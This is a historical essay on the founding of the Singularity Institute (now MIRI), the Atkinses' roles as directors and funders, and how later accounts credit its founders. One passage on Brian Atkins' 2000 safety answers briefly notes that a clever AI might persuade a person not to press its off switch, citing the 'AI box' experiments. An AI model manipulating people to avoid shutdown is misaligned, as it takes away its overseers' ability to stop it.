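Brian and Sabine were both directors within seven weeks of the incorporation. Brian's signature and Sabine's introduction to the list give no other title, so it is unknown whether either was also president, secretary or treasurer. The tax returns that MIRI lists should show any such office, along with each director's weekly hours and pay.

It is also not known whether the institute paid them, but it probably didn't. *Yudkowsky*, a 2005 blog post copied from Wikipedia, describes the executive director appointed in March 2004 as the institute's second full-time employee, after Yudkowsky. That rules out a full-time salary for either Atkins before then, though not a small fee or expenses. While the couple were the main funders, a salary would also have mostly returned their own money to them, minus tax.

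The dates they left the board are also unknown. The last clear evidence of their service is Brian's announcement of November 2002, so each served for at least two years. In May 2004 the institute advertised an updated web page about its "mission, board, staff and accomplishments", and archived copies of that page may narrow the dates.

If the three founders made up the whole board, the couple held two of its three votes and could have overruled Yudkowsky on anything, including his research. Brian's messages to the list show no sign of the nervous meddling that Yudkowsky had warned about in his plan. He defended the project there, sometimes more confidently than he had reason to.

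### Brian Atkins answers for the institute

Brian spoke for the institute in public more than anyone except Yudkowsky. In September 2000 he distinguished its work from that of John Smart's website. Over the next two months, other members asked whether building a superintelligence was a good idea.

The first exchange began with an argument over whether to give money to the Extropy Institute. Yudkowsky was in favour. He supposed that it would spend $1 million in all before the Singularity and contribute 0.01 per cent to its success. With about six billion people alive, that came to 600,000 lives, or six lives for every ten dollars. He reached the same figure by supposing that the Extropy Institute brought the Singularity forward by four days, since about 150,000 people die each day. He doubted that the Red Cross could save another six lives with another thousand dollars.

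Samantha Atkins, who was not related to the couple, objected to the assumption in both versions that the Singularity would save everybody. She was not sure that reaching it would help billions of people instead of destroying them, and she thought the work had to be much broader than racing towards it.

Atkins replied on 24 October that when Yudkowsky spoke of the Singularity "he means a friendly one". Atkins thought the Extropy Institute had a large part in making a friendly outcome more likely, because without its discussions AI researchers would do "clueless stuff" that was more likely to end badly. He admitted they did so anyway, but said at least some were waking up to "the all important friendly AI issue".

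This cleared up what Yudkowsky meant but did not answer Samantha. Calling the goal a friendly Singularity does not make a friendly one more likely, and the number of lives saved depends on how likely it is. If hurrying raised the chance of a bad outcome even slightly, it could cause far more deaths than the four days gained would prevent.

Brian's reply helps date the institute's aims. The word "Friendly" on its return for 2000 may date only from 2001, but Brian was already using the phrase "friendly AI" less than three months after the incorporation. The founders' public position had changed considerably since January, when Yudkowsky's plan put speed first.

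### "Off switch" and "on switch"

Two weeks later Spike Jones, a list member who called himself a big fan of the institute's people, asked Brian about safety, making what he called "one semi-serious point" in a mostly joking thread. He had noticed that the nanotechnology writers Eric Drexler and Ralph Merkle mentioned safeguards whenever they spoke in public, such as Merkle's "broadcast architecture", in which tiny self-copying machines carry no instructions of their own and depend on signals from outside. Jones asked what the institute's equivalent was, and whether it would have an off switch if something went wrong. He said he could understand some of the criticism the institute was getting if it was rushing ahead without safety measures.

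Brian answered that everything was still at the conceptual stage, or perhaps before it. He said the institute would work on safety as it went along and would probably publish a conceptual paper on the subject fairly soon. An off switch was "not currently in the plans", though one might become possible later. He said the main intention was to reduce all possible risks before hitting the "on switch".

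He compared this with the Foresight Institute, which wanted to reduce the risks of nanotechnology before the public got hold of it. He thought Foresight had no real control over the outcome, but that the Singularity Institute did, because it would have "perfect control over the initial conditions" and could simulate how events might go from there.

Yudkowsky released the draft of the promised paper, *Creating Friendly AI*, a little over five months later. The claim about control was much weaker, because the makers of a seed AI control only its first version. Simulations would not help much either, because an accurate simulation of a mind cleverer than its designers would have to be about as clever as that mind, and so about as dangerous.

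A better argument against relying on an off switch, which Brian did not make, is that a sufficiently clever AI might talk a person out of pressing it. Yudkowsky's success in his 2002 "AI box" experiments gave some support to that worry.

In a postscript, Brian said that the institute had recently found a rival AI project, due for completion by about 2003, and gave it a "significant (greater than zero)" chance of waking up. He did not name the project, and no such machine appeared. He also wished that AI had its own equivalent of the Foresight Institute, or that Foresight would broaden its scope to cover all of Bill Joy's worries. Joy, a computer scientist, had published a widely read warning about new technologies that spring.

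The Singularity Institute took on some of that job itself. In June 2001 it published guidelines on Friendly AI, which the 2005 Wikipedia text compares to Foresight's guidelines on safe nanotechnology. Brian had promised only to reduce the risks before switching the machine on, but by May 2004 the institute had adopted a stricter rule. Emerson (2004), in *The SIAI Voice by the Singularity Institute*, wrote that the institute would not start a project that might threaten humanity's survival until somebody had proved that the net result would be good for everyone.

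Brian did not always write for the institute when he used his title. In April 2001 the economist Robin Hanson quoted a report on nanotechnology, published after a National Science Foundation conference, whose section on the brain dismissed some popular "nightmarish" scenarios as science fiction. Brian objected to the word "nightmarish" and asked why someone with "such obvious biases" was writing important reports. He signed that as "Director" too, which shows that he held the post but not that the board had agreed to what he wrote.

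### Sabine Atkins and the website

Sabine left a much smaller public record. She was a founder and a director, and in September 2000, as the institute was setting up its website, she said she was moving into web development and system administration. She did not say that she was doing this work for the institute.

Rice's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* names Yudkowsky as the author of the institute's early news page. The institute's site also hosted his Singularitarian mailing list, with a note that readers should think of the list as under his personal control. Yudkowsky could have written the pages while someone else ran the server, though. Rice also lists a major upgrade of the site on 1 October 2002 but doesn't name the people who did it.

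By May 2004 the institute was looking for volunteers to design a new website. It wanted the site ready for the release of the film *I, Robot* that July, to argue that Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics would not make an AI moral. Emerson thanked nine volunteers by name in the same bulletin. Sabine was not among them, though such a list might have left out directors.

Sabine Atkins may well have done unpaid work on servers, accounts or letters, since the institute had one research fellow and no public office, but this is a guess without a document to confirm it.

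### The search for a manager

Yudkowsky did most of the daily work that can be traced to a particular person, including the paperwork he had hoped to leave to somebody else. The Atkinses gave him money and a board, but they did not provide the manager he wanted.

The institute began to share out the work in the autumn of 2002, shortly before the couple's funding ended. It appointed Christian Rovner as volunteer coordinator on 6 September and announced a mailing list for volunteers a month later. The 2005 Wikipedia text describes Rovner as full-time, but he was probably unpaid, since Emerson thanked him among the volunteers in 2004.

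On 30 April 2003 Yudkowsky posted an update on the institute to the SL4 list. According to Rice, he wrote that the institute needed an executive director and bright programmers, and mentioned a planned book on rationality that might attract talented people. An executive director is someone the board hires to run the organization, and need not be a board member.

The Atkinses' money had stopped six months earlier and the stopgap gift had run out, so the institute needed a manager who could raise funds. The search made it fairly clear that neither Brian nor Sabine would take the job. Neither had been doing it before, so the search did not displace them.

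### Tyler Emerson takes over

The search for an executive director took ten months. The institute announced Tyler Emerson's appointment on 4 March 2004, according to his bulletin. Wikipedia gives 11 March as the date the institute hired him, which may be the day he started work. The bulletin is the better source for the announcement, since Emerson published it just ten weeks later.

Emerson had helped John Smart organize the first Accelerating Change Conference, a yearly meeting at Stanford University. In 2000 Brian had been content to leave conferences and publicity to Smart, but now the institute had hired one of Smart's collaborators to handle them. Emerson's job was "guiding the Institute", with an emphasis on fundraising, marketing and planning. In April Michael Anissimov joined him as part-time advocacy director, to represent the institute at conferences and write for a wider public.

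Emerson and Anissimov took over Brian's most visible work. Emerson now sought funding, and both men spoke for the institute. The May 2004 bulletin lists staff, volunteers and donors but mentions neither Atkins, though one of them could have been the anonymous donor who gave $200.

The board still had the final say over the institute. If Brian and Sabine were directors in March 2004, they would normally have voted on Emerson's appointment, and he would have answered to them afterwards. That October the institute set up an advisory board, which did not replace the directors. Its first members were the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Christine Peterson of the Foresight Institute. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the ageing researcher Aubrey de Grey joined later that year.

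### The move to California

The institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area on 2 February 2005. Emerson moved to Sunnyvale and Yudkowsky to Santa Clara. Anissimov also moved to Santa Clara in August, when the institute hired him full-time.

The move did not affect who sat on the board, since the institute remained a Georgia corporation and its directors could vote from anywhere. The move ended any remaining arrangement for Yudkowsky to live on the Atkinses' property, though he may have moved out earlier.

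By the spring of 2006, outsiders could see the change. *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*, a post on Fight Aging!, a weblog about extending healthy life, praised the institute for turning from a "force-of-will personal venture" into a professional advocacy group since Emerson "took the reins". "Personal venture" fairly describes Yudkowsky's share of the daily work, but it leaves out the Atkinses, who had governed the institute with him and paid for his research during the institute's first two years.

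## How accounts of the founding name its founders

Anyone who looks up the institute's founding today will probably read Wikipedia's account or a page that borrowed from it. Since 2005, Wikipedia's editors have credited the founding to Yudkowsky and Brian Atkins, then to Yudkowsky and both Atkinses, and then to Yudkowsky alone, with funding from the couple. MIRI credits all three. A few other writers name only Yudkowsky.

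### How Wikipedia's wording changed

Rice's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the creation of Wikipedia's article on the institute to 14 April 2004. By November 2005, when a blogger copied it under the title *Yudkowsky*, the article read like the work of a supporter, with a claim that the institute had made "yet another strong showing" at a Foresight Institute meeting.

That version named two founders, "artificial intelligence researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and internet entrepreneur Brian Atkins". It also credited Brian with some of the thinking. The two men had founded the institute "after extended discussions" about smarter-than-human intelligence, and both believed that a seed AI was possible within a few decades. Later accounts describe Brian as a funder or founder, but none credits him with ideas.

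The 2005 version left Sabine out, which is odd because the same passage linked to the articles of incorporation. The writer may not have recognized her there under the name Stoeckel, or may have thought of the institute as the work of the two men who posted about it most.

By April 2011 an editor had added Sabine Atkins to the Wikipedia article. That month's version, *Singularity Institute*, credits the founding to "AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and Internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins". One footnote supported the year 2000, and another, a news story from September 2007, supported the credit to Yudkowsky. The Atkinses had no footnote, so Wikipedia's rules let any editor remove or rewrite the claim about them.

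A later copy, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, says that Yudkowsky founded the institute "with funding from Brian and Sabine Atkins". Its opening sentence names him as the only founder, and the couple first appear in the history section.

That copy is undated, but some of its footnotes give the date an editor last visited the source. The latest date is 27 August 2018, and one of the sources visited that day is a *Financial Times* article that supports the founding sentence. Somebody was therefore working on that sentence in late August 2018, so that is the most likely time for the change. An editor could also have changed the wording earlier and added the sources later. The article's public edit history would show when the change happened and might explain it, since Wikipedia keeps every version of an article along with any reason the editor gave.

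The cited sources may explain the change. The founding sentence now had three, the first of which was the Future of Life Institute's *MIRI* (2015), a profile by a nonprofit that works on the risks of powerful technologies. The profile says that Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute and that it was "initially funded by Internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins". An editor who wanted a published source for the couple could have used this one, and following it closely would have meant changing them from founders to funders.

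The Wikipedia article's opening no longer says who founded the institute. In 2026 the article called Yudkowsky a "co-founder" in passing, implying that he had partners without naming any, and its history section still had "with funding from". The article's wording has also spread to LittleSis, a database of connections between powerful people and organizations, which reproduces the whole article, including the table of contents and "edit" links.

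### The "Internet entrepreneurs"

Calling both Atkinses "Internet entrepreneurs" is a mistake, at least judging by what they wrote about themselves. The term fits Brian, who founded Hypermart, but Sabine had introduced herself as a foreign language correspondent who was moving into web work. She could not have been Brian's partner in building Hypermart, because its sale was announced in August 1998 and he wrote that they first met that December. She may have had a business of her own, but she did not mention one.

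The mistake probably came from an edit. In 2005 the label was singular and applied to Brian. When somebody added Sabine's name after his, they seem to have made the noun plural to match.

The Future of Life Institute's 2015 profile uses the same phrase as the 2011 copy of the Wikipedia article, with the same capital letter. The writer also spoke to people at MIRI, and the profile quotes Yudkowsky, Luke Muehlhauser and Nate Soares. But Muehlhauser first visited the institute in 2011, long after the couple had stopped funding it, and Yudkowsky knew Sabine. So the writer more likely took the names and the label from Wikipedia than from them. The writer or somebody at MIRI could have changed "founders" to "funders".

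If so, a Wikipedia editor relied on a profile that had relied on Wikipedia. The rewrite rightly removed the false label, but it also removed the title of founder from two people, based on a source that probably had no independent information about them.

### The institute's own account

MIRI's current history page begins in 2000: "Eliezer Yudkowsky, along with Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded MIRI". This agrees with the institute's early website, which named all three as the people who had incorporated it.

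Two reference sites name the same three founders. Rice lists them in his timeline and notes that Sabine was then Sabine Stoeckel. The wiki of the EA Forum, the main discussion site of effective altruism, lists them alphabetically, with the Atkinses first and Yudkowsky last. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Volunteers revised the wiki's entry several times between May 2021 and July 2022, and the last of these versions still named all three founders.

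These accounts agree because they share a source. The EA Forum entry cites the institute's "About SIAI" page from 2000, and Rice's wording closely follows the institute's early statement, including the detail about Sabine's name. They therefore count as one source, but a good one, because the institute wrote its first account when all three founders were involved and has little to gain now from crediting two donors who stopped giving in 2002.

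The early website used the legal term "incorporated", while Rice and MIRI write "founded". A person can help incorporate an organization by signing a form, but most people would expect a founder to have done more.

### Accounts that name only Yudkowsky

Edge, a website that publishes essays and conversations by scientists and other thinkers, has a short biography titled *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky*. It describes MIRI as an institute "which he co-founded in 2001". The year is wrong and may come from the tax exemption of April 2001. Contributors often supply their own biographies, so Yudkowsky may have written the line or approved it. "Co-founded" implies that he had partners, but the biography does not name them.

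The article *LessWrong* on RationalWiki, a site that mostly criticizes pseudoscience, credits only Yudkowsky: "Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the nonprofit Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence". The article is about the community blog he started in 2009 and is mostly unfriendly to him, so admiration does not explain why it leaves out the Atkinses.

The article's source for the founding is the institute's tax return for 2000. The return is a good source for the institute's purpose, which the article quotes, but a poor one for who founded it, because the form has no line for founders. The directors listed should include both Atkinses, so the return cited for a sole founder probably names that person and the Atkinses.

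In April 2024, Google's information panel for *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* had the line "Founder: Eliezer Yudkowsky". The panel's description came from Wikipedia, but Wikipedia's opening paragraph no longer named a founder by then, so the founder line may have come from another database or an older version of the article.

### Counting the accounts

| Date | Account | Wording | The Atkinses' role |
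|---|---|---|---|
| November 2005 | *Yudkowsky*, from Wikipedia | "artificial intelligence researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and internet entrepreneur Brian Atkins" | Brian a founder, Sabine absent |
| April 2011 | *Singularity Institute*, from Wikipedia | "AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and Internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins" | Founders |
| 2013 or later | Edge | "which he co-founded in 2001" | Absent |
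| October 2015 | Future of Life Institute | "initially funded by Internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins" | Funders |
| 2017, later updated | *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* | "Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins (then Sabine Stoeckel) and Eliezer Yudkowsky" | Founders |
| August 2018 or later | *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, from Wikipedia | "with funding from Brian and Sabine Atkins" | Funders |
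| August 2018 or later | LittleSis | "with funding from Brian and Sabine Atkins" | Funders |
| March 2021 | *LessWrong*, from RationalWiki | "Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the nonprofit Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence" | Absent |
| July 2022 | EA Forum | "Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky" | Founders |
| April 2024 | *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, from Google | "Founder: Eliezer Yudkowsky" | Absent |
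| July 2026 | MIRI | "Eliezer Yudkowsky, along with Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded MIRI" | Founders |

Eight of these eleven accounts name at least one of the Atkinses, but only four call both of them founders. Three call the couple funders, one names only Brian and calls him a founder, and three mention neither.

The count looks worse for the couple when accounts that share a source are counted once. MIRI, Rice and the EA Forum repeat the institute's own story, and LittleSis copied Wikipedia. Counting only the latest of the three Wikipedia versions leaves six separate accounts: MIRI, Wikipedia, the Future of Life Institute, Edge, RationalWiki and Google. Three of them name the couple, and only MIRI calls them founders.

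Every account that tells the institute's history names at least Brian. The three accounts that name neither Atkins are a biography of Yudkowsky, an article about a blog and a panel a few lines long. Eleven accounts are too few to show whether newspapers and books usually name the Atkinses, and many of the eleven are reference pages, which are the most likely to mention early donors.

### Four senses of "founder"

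American nonprofit law recognizes incorporators, directors and officers, but it doesn't define "founder". Writers can therefore disagree about who founded the institute while agreeing on what happened. They may use the word for the person who had the idea, the people who signed the incorporation papers, the people who funded it, or the people who did the work.

| Sense | Yudkowsky | Brian Atkins | Sabine Atkins |
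|---|---|---|---|
| Had the idea | Yes, in writing | Discussed it, according to Wikipedia in 2005 | No evidence |
| Signed the papers | Yes, by the institute's account | Yes, by the institute's account | Yes, by the institute's account |
| Paid | No | Yes | Jointly, according to Brian in 2002 |
| Did the work | Research and much of the paperwork | Served on the board, spoke for the institute | Served on the board |

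Yudkowsky has the best claim to the idea, and the earliest by some years. According to Rice, he wrote the first version of the essay "Staring into the Singularity" in November 1996, when he was 17, and published the first version of a design, "Coding a Transhuman AI", in 1998. Members of his Singularitarian list heard about *The Plan to Singularity*, then titled "Creating the Singularity", in September 1999, ten months before the incorporation. The published plan included the institute.

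Yudkowsky did most of the work and was the institute's only announced researcher until June 2004. Anyone who wants to call him the sole founder can add that the institute survived the loss of the Atkinses' money, and that another donor might have done what they did, but without him there would have been no research to fund.

That last step is the weakest. *The Plan to Singularity* had been public for months without leading to an institute, and nobody else is known to have offered to support Yudkowsky full-time in 2000. So the evidence supports calling him the institute's intellectual founder, but "sole founder" implies that nobody else was needed.

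The case for three co-founders is that an institute's founders are the people who set it up and agree to govern it, rather than whoever had the idea. By the institute's own account, three people did so in July 2000. Within weeks, Brian was signing his messages as a director, Sabine had introduced herself as one, and Yudkowsky was the institute's research fellow.

Peter Thiel probably gave more than the Atkinses did, yet no account in the table calls him a founder. He arrived more than five years after the institute began and joined only its advisory board. The Atkinses were there at the start and accepted legal responsibility for running the institute, and calling them funders hides that difference.

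There are two objections to the three-founder account. The articles may carry fewer than three signatures, though that would not change who held board seats. The account also groups together people who contributed very unequally. Sabine had moved to the United States that same month, and no document shows what she did to set up the institute, though she could have taken part from Germany by email.

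Accounts that call the couple funders rely on the best-documented fact, since Brian and Yudkowsky both wrote publicly about the money. Brian was paying before the institute existed, and in June 2000 he described the work he was funding as "Eliezer's AI/Singularity research". By that description, the project was Yudkowsky's, Brian was its patron, and the institute gave their arrangement a legal form.

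But Brian wrote that seven weeks before the incorporation. By autumn he was answering for the institute's safety plans and writing about what "we" would do, which is more than a patron normally does. The phrase "with funding from" is accurate, but it implies that the couple were outside an organization they were helping to govern.

MIRI's "along with" is the fairest short wording. It keeps Yudkowsky as the main founder and still gives the Atkinses the title.

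The choice of word matters most for Sabine. The money came from a company that Brian had sold before he met her, and the evidence that she shared in the giving is his announcement of November 2002, which he made on behalf of them both. The only role she claimed for herself, on the Extropians list, was a seat on the board, and "funder" leaves that out.

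## Why many accounts leave the Atkinses out

Three of the eleven accounts compared above mention neither Atkins, and three more call the couple funders. There are six likely reasons, and most of them imply something about which writers would leave the couple out. Comparing the accounts can therefore test these reasons, but only roughly, because there are few accounts and some copy others.

### Yudkowsky's name was on the documents

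Yudkowsky wrote nearly everything the institute published in its early years, so a writer who starts from the publications has little reason to look for anyone else. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* has sixteen dated entries between the incorporation and the end of the couple's funding in November 2002. Seven concern Yudkowsky's writing or the "AI box" experiments he ran, and the couple appear only in the entry for the incorporation. The end of their funding has no entry.

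Yudkowsky also made the announcements. In 2001 the Foresight Institute credited him with the notice of the tax exemption, and credited him again when the draft on Friendly AI opened for comment. Brian Atkins also promoted the draft. On 19 April 2001, the day after its release, he asked the Extropians to read it and "provide us some useful feedback", and wondered about offering a free lunch in Atlanta for any comment the institute used. But his request was one post in a long discussion, and the draft carried Yudkowsky's name.

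By 2004 the institute was also using Yudkowsky's reputation to raise money. In his May bulletin, Emerson called Yudkowsky "one of the leading experts on the singularity" and included a question-and-answer piece with him, but for the board he gave only a link to a web page.

If this is the reason, the couple should appear mainly in accounts that rely on the institute's corporate records, rather than in those by writers who knew it through Yudkowsky's work. This is mostly true. Rice, the EA Forum and MIRI follow the institute's early account of itself and name all three founders, while Edge's biography, which is mainly about Yudkowsky's research, names only him. The exception is RationalWiki, which cites the tax return for 2000 but credits only Yudkowsky.

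However, this explains Yudkowsky's presence in all eleven accounts better than the couple's absence from three, because a writer can easily credit him with the ideas and them with the money.

### The money stopped before the institute was well known

The couple stopped paying in November 2002, and the earliest of the eleven accounts dates from 2005. There are no earlier accounts for comparison, so the best test of whether timing matters is to compare the Atkinses with a later donor. If it does, Peter Thiel, who first offered money in December 2005, should appear more often than they do.

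Short summaries mention Thiel but leave out the Atkinses. The overview at the top of Rice's timeline describes Thiel as a key donor, and a list of sample questions for readers uses his gift as its example of a big donation. *Timeline of AI safety*, a companion page on the same wiki, lists Thiel and Jaan Tallinn as "key funders of the early ecosystem" in its passage on 2000 to 2012. Wikipedia's longer text, which LittleSis copied, names both Thiel and the Atkinses.

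| Person | LittleSis, from Wikipedia | Overview in Rice's timeline | Timelines Wiki on 2000 to 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Yes | Yes | No |
| Brian and Sabine Atkins | Yes | No | No |
| Peter Thiel, donor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Jaan Tallinn, donor | No | No | Yes |
| Edwin Evans, donor | No | No | No |
| Robert Zahra, donor | No | No | No |
| Tyler Emerson, manager | No | Yes | No |
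| Michael Vassar, manager | No | Yes | No |

But Thiel also gave more than the Atkinses, and he was famous. Two other later donors, Evans and Zahra, probably gave more than the Atkinses too, yet neither appears in any of the three texts. So fame seems to have mattered more than the date or size of the gift.

Arriving early may even have made the Atkinses more likely to be mentioned. They were no more famous than Evans or Zahra, but a history of the institute has to begin with its founding, which gives a writer a place to mention them.

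Ignorance is also an unlikely explanation for the omissions in the two timelines. Further down each page, the entry for 27 July 2000 lists all three founders and gives Sabine's earlier surname. Unless different people wrote the summaries and the entries, the writers knew about the couple and left them out of the summaries, where they had less space.

### Later writers were following an idea

The institute moved to California in 2005, changed its formal purpose in 2007 and took a new name in 2013. Someone writing about how people came to worry about AI might therefore treat the Georgia years as background. If this explains the omission, the couple should appear in histories of the organization but not in histories of AI risk.

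Histories of the organization do include the Atkinses. The only example of a history of the idea is the Timelines Wiki passage, which covers the institute's creation and its change of mission from creating friendly AI to reducing the risk of unfriendly AI. It leaves out both the Atkinses and Yudkowsky, which fits a writer who was interested in the subject more than the founders, although the passage does mention two funders.

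The Wikipedia text copied by LittleSis also makes the couple easy to skip. They appear in the sentence about the institute's original purpose, which was to accelerate AI. The next sentence covers Yudkowsky's later concern about the risks and the institute's move to Silicon Valley. A writer interested in AI risk would naturally start with that sentence.

The Atkinses were part of the early history of friendly AI as well as the earlier effort to speed AI up. Brian was writing about friendly AI in October 2000, and Yudkowsky published *Creating Friendly AI* while the couple were paying him.

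The name change had less effect on who got credit. RationalWiki uses the old name but leaves the couple out, while MIRI uses the new name and includes them.

### Profiles have one main character

Writers often build a profile around one person, and they may have left the Atkinses out as minor figures. If so, these accounts should also leave out Emerson, who ran the institute from 2004, and Michael Vassar, its president from 2009 to 2012.

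Wikipedia's text, as copied on LittleSis, names the Atkinses, who paid for the research for two and a half years. It doesn't name the people who ran the institute for the next eleven years, including Luke Muehlhauser, who was executive director from 2011 to 2015.

The Atkinses did worse in the overview of Rice's timeline, where several periods are the tenures of managers, including Emerson and Vassar. The institute had no manager in its first years, so the overview defines 1998 to 2002 by Yudkowsky's publications. The Atkinses were directors and donors, so they had no obvious place in a summary arranged by managers and publications.

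Biographies of Yudkowsky fit the explanation best. Edge's biography and one on Yandex Books, an online bookseller, both call him a co-founder without naming the others. Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* introduces him as a "stubbornly original theorist" who is "no one's follower", and refers readers to his own website or the institute's for more background. A writer interested mainly in how he thinks has little reason to mention who paid his rent in 2001.

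### Copies of copies

Writers who copy an earlier summary also copy its choice of names. Accounts share wording and mistakes, as we would expect if copying matters. LittleSis copied Wikipedia, and the Timelines Wiki entry for the founding is almost word for word the same as the one in Rice's timeline.

In both cases, though, the copies kept the Atkinses' names. Copying can spread an omission only after a person or program has left the names out, which seems to happen when they shorten the text or fit it into a form.

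A recent example is the record on the *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* in Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, which lists only Yudkowsky under "Founded By." In March 2026 the site used an AI model to check the record against its source. The model rated the record only partly correct because the source listed three co-founders. The other two were dropped at some point between the source and the database. They may be missing from Google's "Founder" line for the same reason, although its source is unknown.

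Old text can also last for years after it becomes wrong. The Yandex Books biography still describes Yudkowsky as working full-time for the Singularity Institute, a name the organization gave up in 2013.

Programs can now write new summaries as well as copy old ones. LLMpedia's *Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in an encyclopedia generated by language models, credits the founding to Yudkowsky and Brian but not Sabine, as Wikipedia did in 2005. The model may have learned that version from old text or made its own mistake. The site warns that its entries may contain invented facts, so the entry isn't evidence of what happened in 2000.

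### Old mailing lists are hard to search

Most of the detailed evidence about the couple is in the archives of the Extropians and SL4 mailing lists, which were hard to find and use for years. The site that held the main Extropians archive blocked search engines from indexing it, so its messages did not show up on Google. Around 2012 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who had been on the list, noticed this and put up a mirror that search engines could index.

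The archive was not easy to use, even for people who could reach it. *Extropians*, an index page from another mirror, lists 1,633 messages from a single folder by subject line. The dates run from July 1996 to February 2036, presumably because somebody's computer had the wrong date.

Sabine signed herself "Director, Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence" in two messages whose subject lines don't mention the institute, so someone researching its board would be unlikely to open them. The first, from October 2000, was in a thread called "How many Transhumanist Moms and Dads?". The second, from 20 June 2001, was headed "Ex-post-extro" and thanked the hosts of a gathering.

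The tools have improved since. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* describes a site that its developer built after finding Dai's mirror hard to navigate. Readers can use it to follow a thread or see everything one author posted. It began with about 130,000 messages from some 2,000 authors and grew to 256,000 messages after the developer added the list's successor. The successor's archive starts about a year and a half after the mirror ends, which leaves a gap. The Extropy Institute's own website is in worse condition. Deku-shrub, a transhumanist who has collected the institute's early magazines, called the site slow, broken and inaccessible to newcomers.

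The SL4 archive has a different problem. In its copy of Emerson's bulletin from May 2004, every web address for the institute uses intelligence.org, MIRI's present domain. The institute was still using singinst.org then and did not sell its old name and domain until December 2012. A footer shows that a program generated the page in July 2013, so somebody had probably replaced the old addresses throughout the archive by then. This means the archived messages are not exact copies of what people sent, and a search for the institute's original address could miss some of them.

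Accounts did not start to include the couple after about 2012, as they should have if poor archives had caused the omissions. Wikipedia already named both Atkinses as founders in April 2011, and Google's panel still named neither in 2024. People could also learn who the founders were without the lists, because the institute's early website named all three and the Wayback Machine kept copies.

A better explanation for how little the accounts say about the couple is that the stipend, the free housing and Brian's answers about safety are all in the mailing list archives. A writer who hasn't read them has only the three founders' names and the founding date.

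### Did the couple avoid attention?

Nothing in the couple's public posts suggests that they wanted to hide their part in the institute. Brian signed many messages as a director, with the institute's web address below his name. On 2 October 2000 he told a critic on the open list that the institute should be the least of the critic's worries, because it had no plans to use evolutionary programming, which develops software through trial and selection. He also publicly announced the end of the couple's funding.

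Brian Atkins did not try to become the public face of the project. When someone suggested moving to an orbiting rock before releasing an AI, he defended the institute's plans "as Eliezer described" them. Readers could easily have taken him for a spokesman for Eliezer Yudkowsky's project.

Sabine wrote less. In September 2000 she called herself "just a lurker", someone who reads a list without posting much, but she intended to become more active, and to some extent she did. When a list member found it scary that Brian was a director, Sabine Atkins (2001), in *jm and his worries*, replied that "we want to accelerate the arrival of the Singularity". She signed that message with the institute's name but without her title. The two messages she signed with her title were about other subjects.

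In August 2002 another member described Sabine Atkins as handling media relations for the Extropy Institute. She corrected him about the couple's website, saying it was private and unrelated to that institute. If he was right about the job, she was not avoiding publicity, but the description is his own.

Sabine appears in seven of the eleven accounts and Brian in eight, and the LLMpedia entry widens the gap to two. She never appears without him. The difference is too small to show a general habit of overlooking her, since both accounts that name only Brian may derive from one old Wikipedia text. Still, a writer working from the archives would probably find Brian first, because he argued for the institute in public and wrote about the money, and Sabine's surname changed that summer.

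### When leaving them out misleads

Leaving the couple out is defensible. Short histories rarely list early donors and directors, and this institute has had many of both. Most readers of a paragraph about MIRI will not mind if it omits Evans, Zahra and Emerson. A biography of Yudkowsky that calls him a co-founder is correct even if it does not name the other founders.

The defence fails when an account is presented as complete. The line "Founder: Eliezer Yudkowsky" implies that he was the only founder, which contradicts the institute's own account. A shorter biography that left out the founding would be less misleading.

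A list of funders can mislead in the same way. Timelines Wiki names Thiel and Tallinn as funders for 2000 to 2012, although neither is known to have offered the institute money before December 2005. A reader could easily conclude that they, rather than the Atkinses, got the institute started.

Leaving them out also makes the institute's survival look more certain than it was. Wikipedia's text, as LittleSis reproduces it, goes straight from the founding to the move in 2005 and skips the funding crisis of late 2002. When Yudkowsky appealed for a new backer, he credited the fellowship with "substantial progress" in building a Singularity movement and developing the theory of Friendly AI. By his account, then, the Atkinses had paid for some of the work that historians of AI risk now write about.
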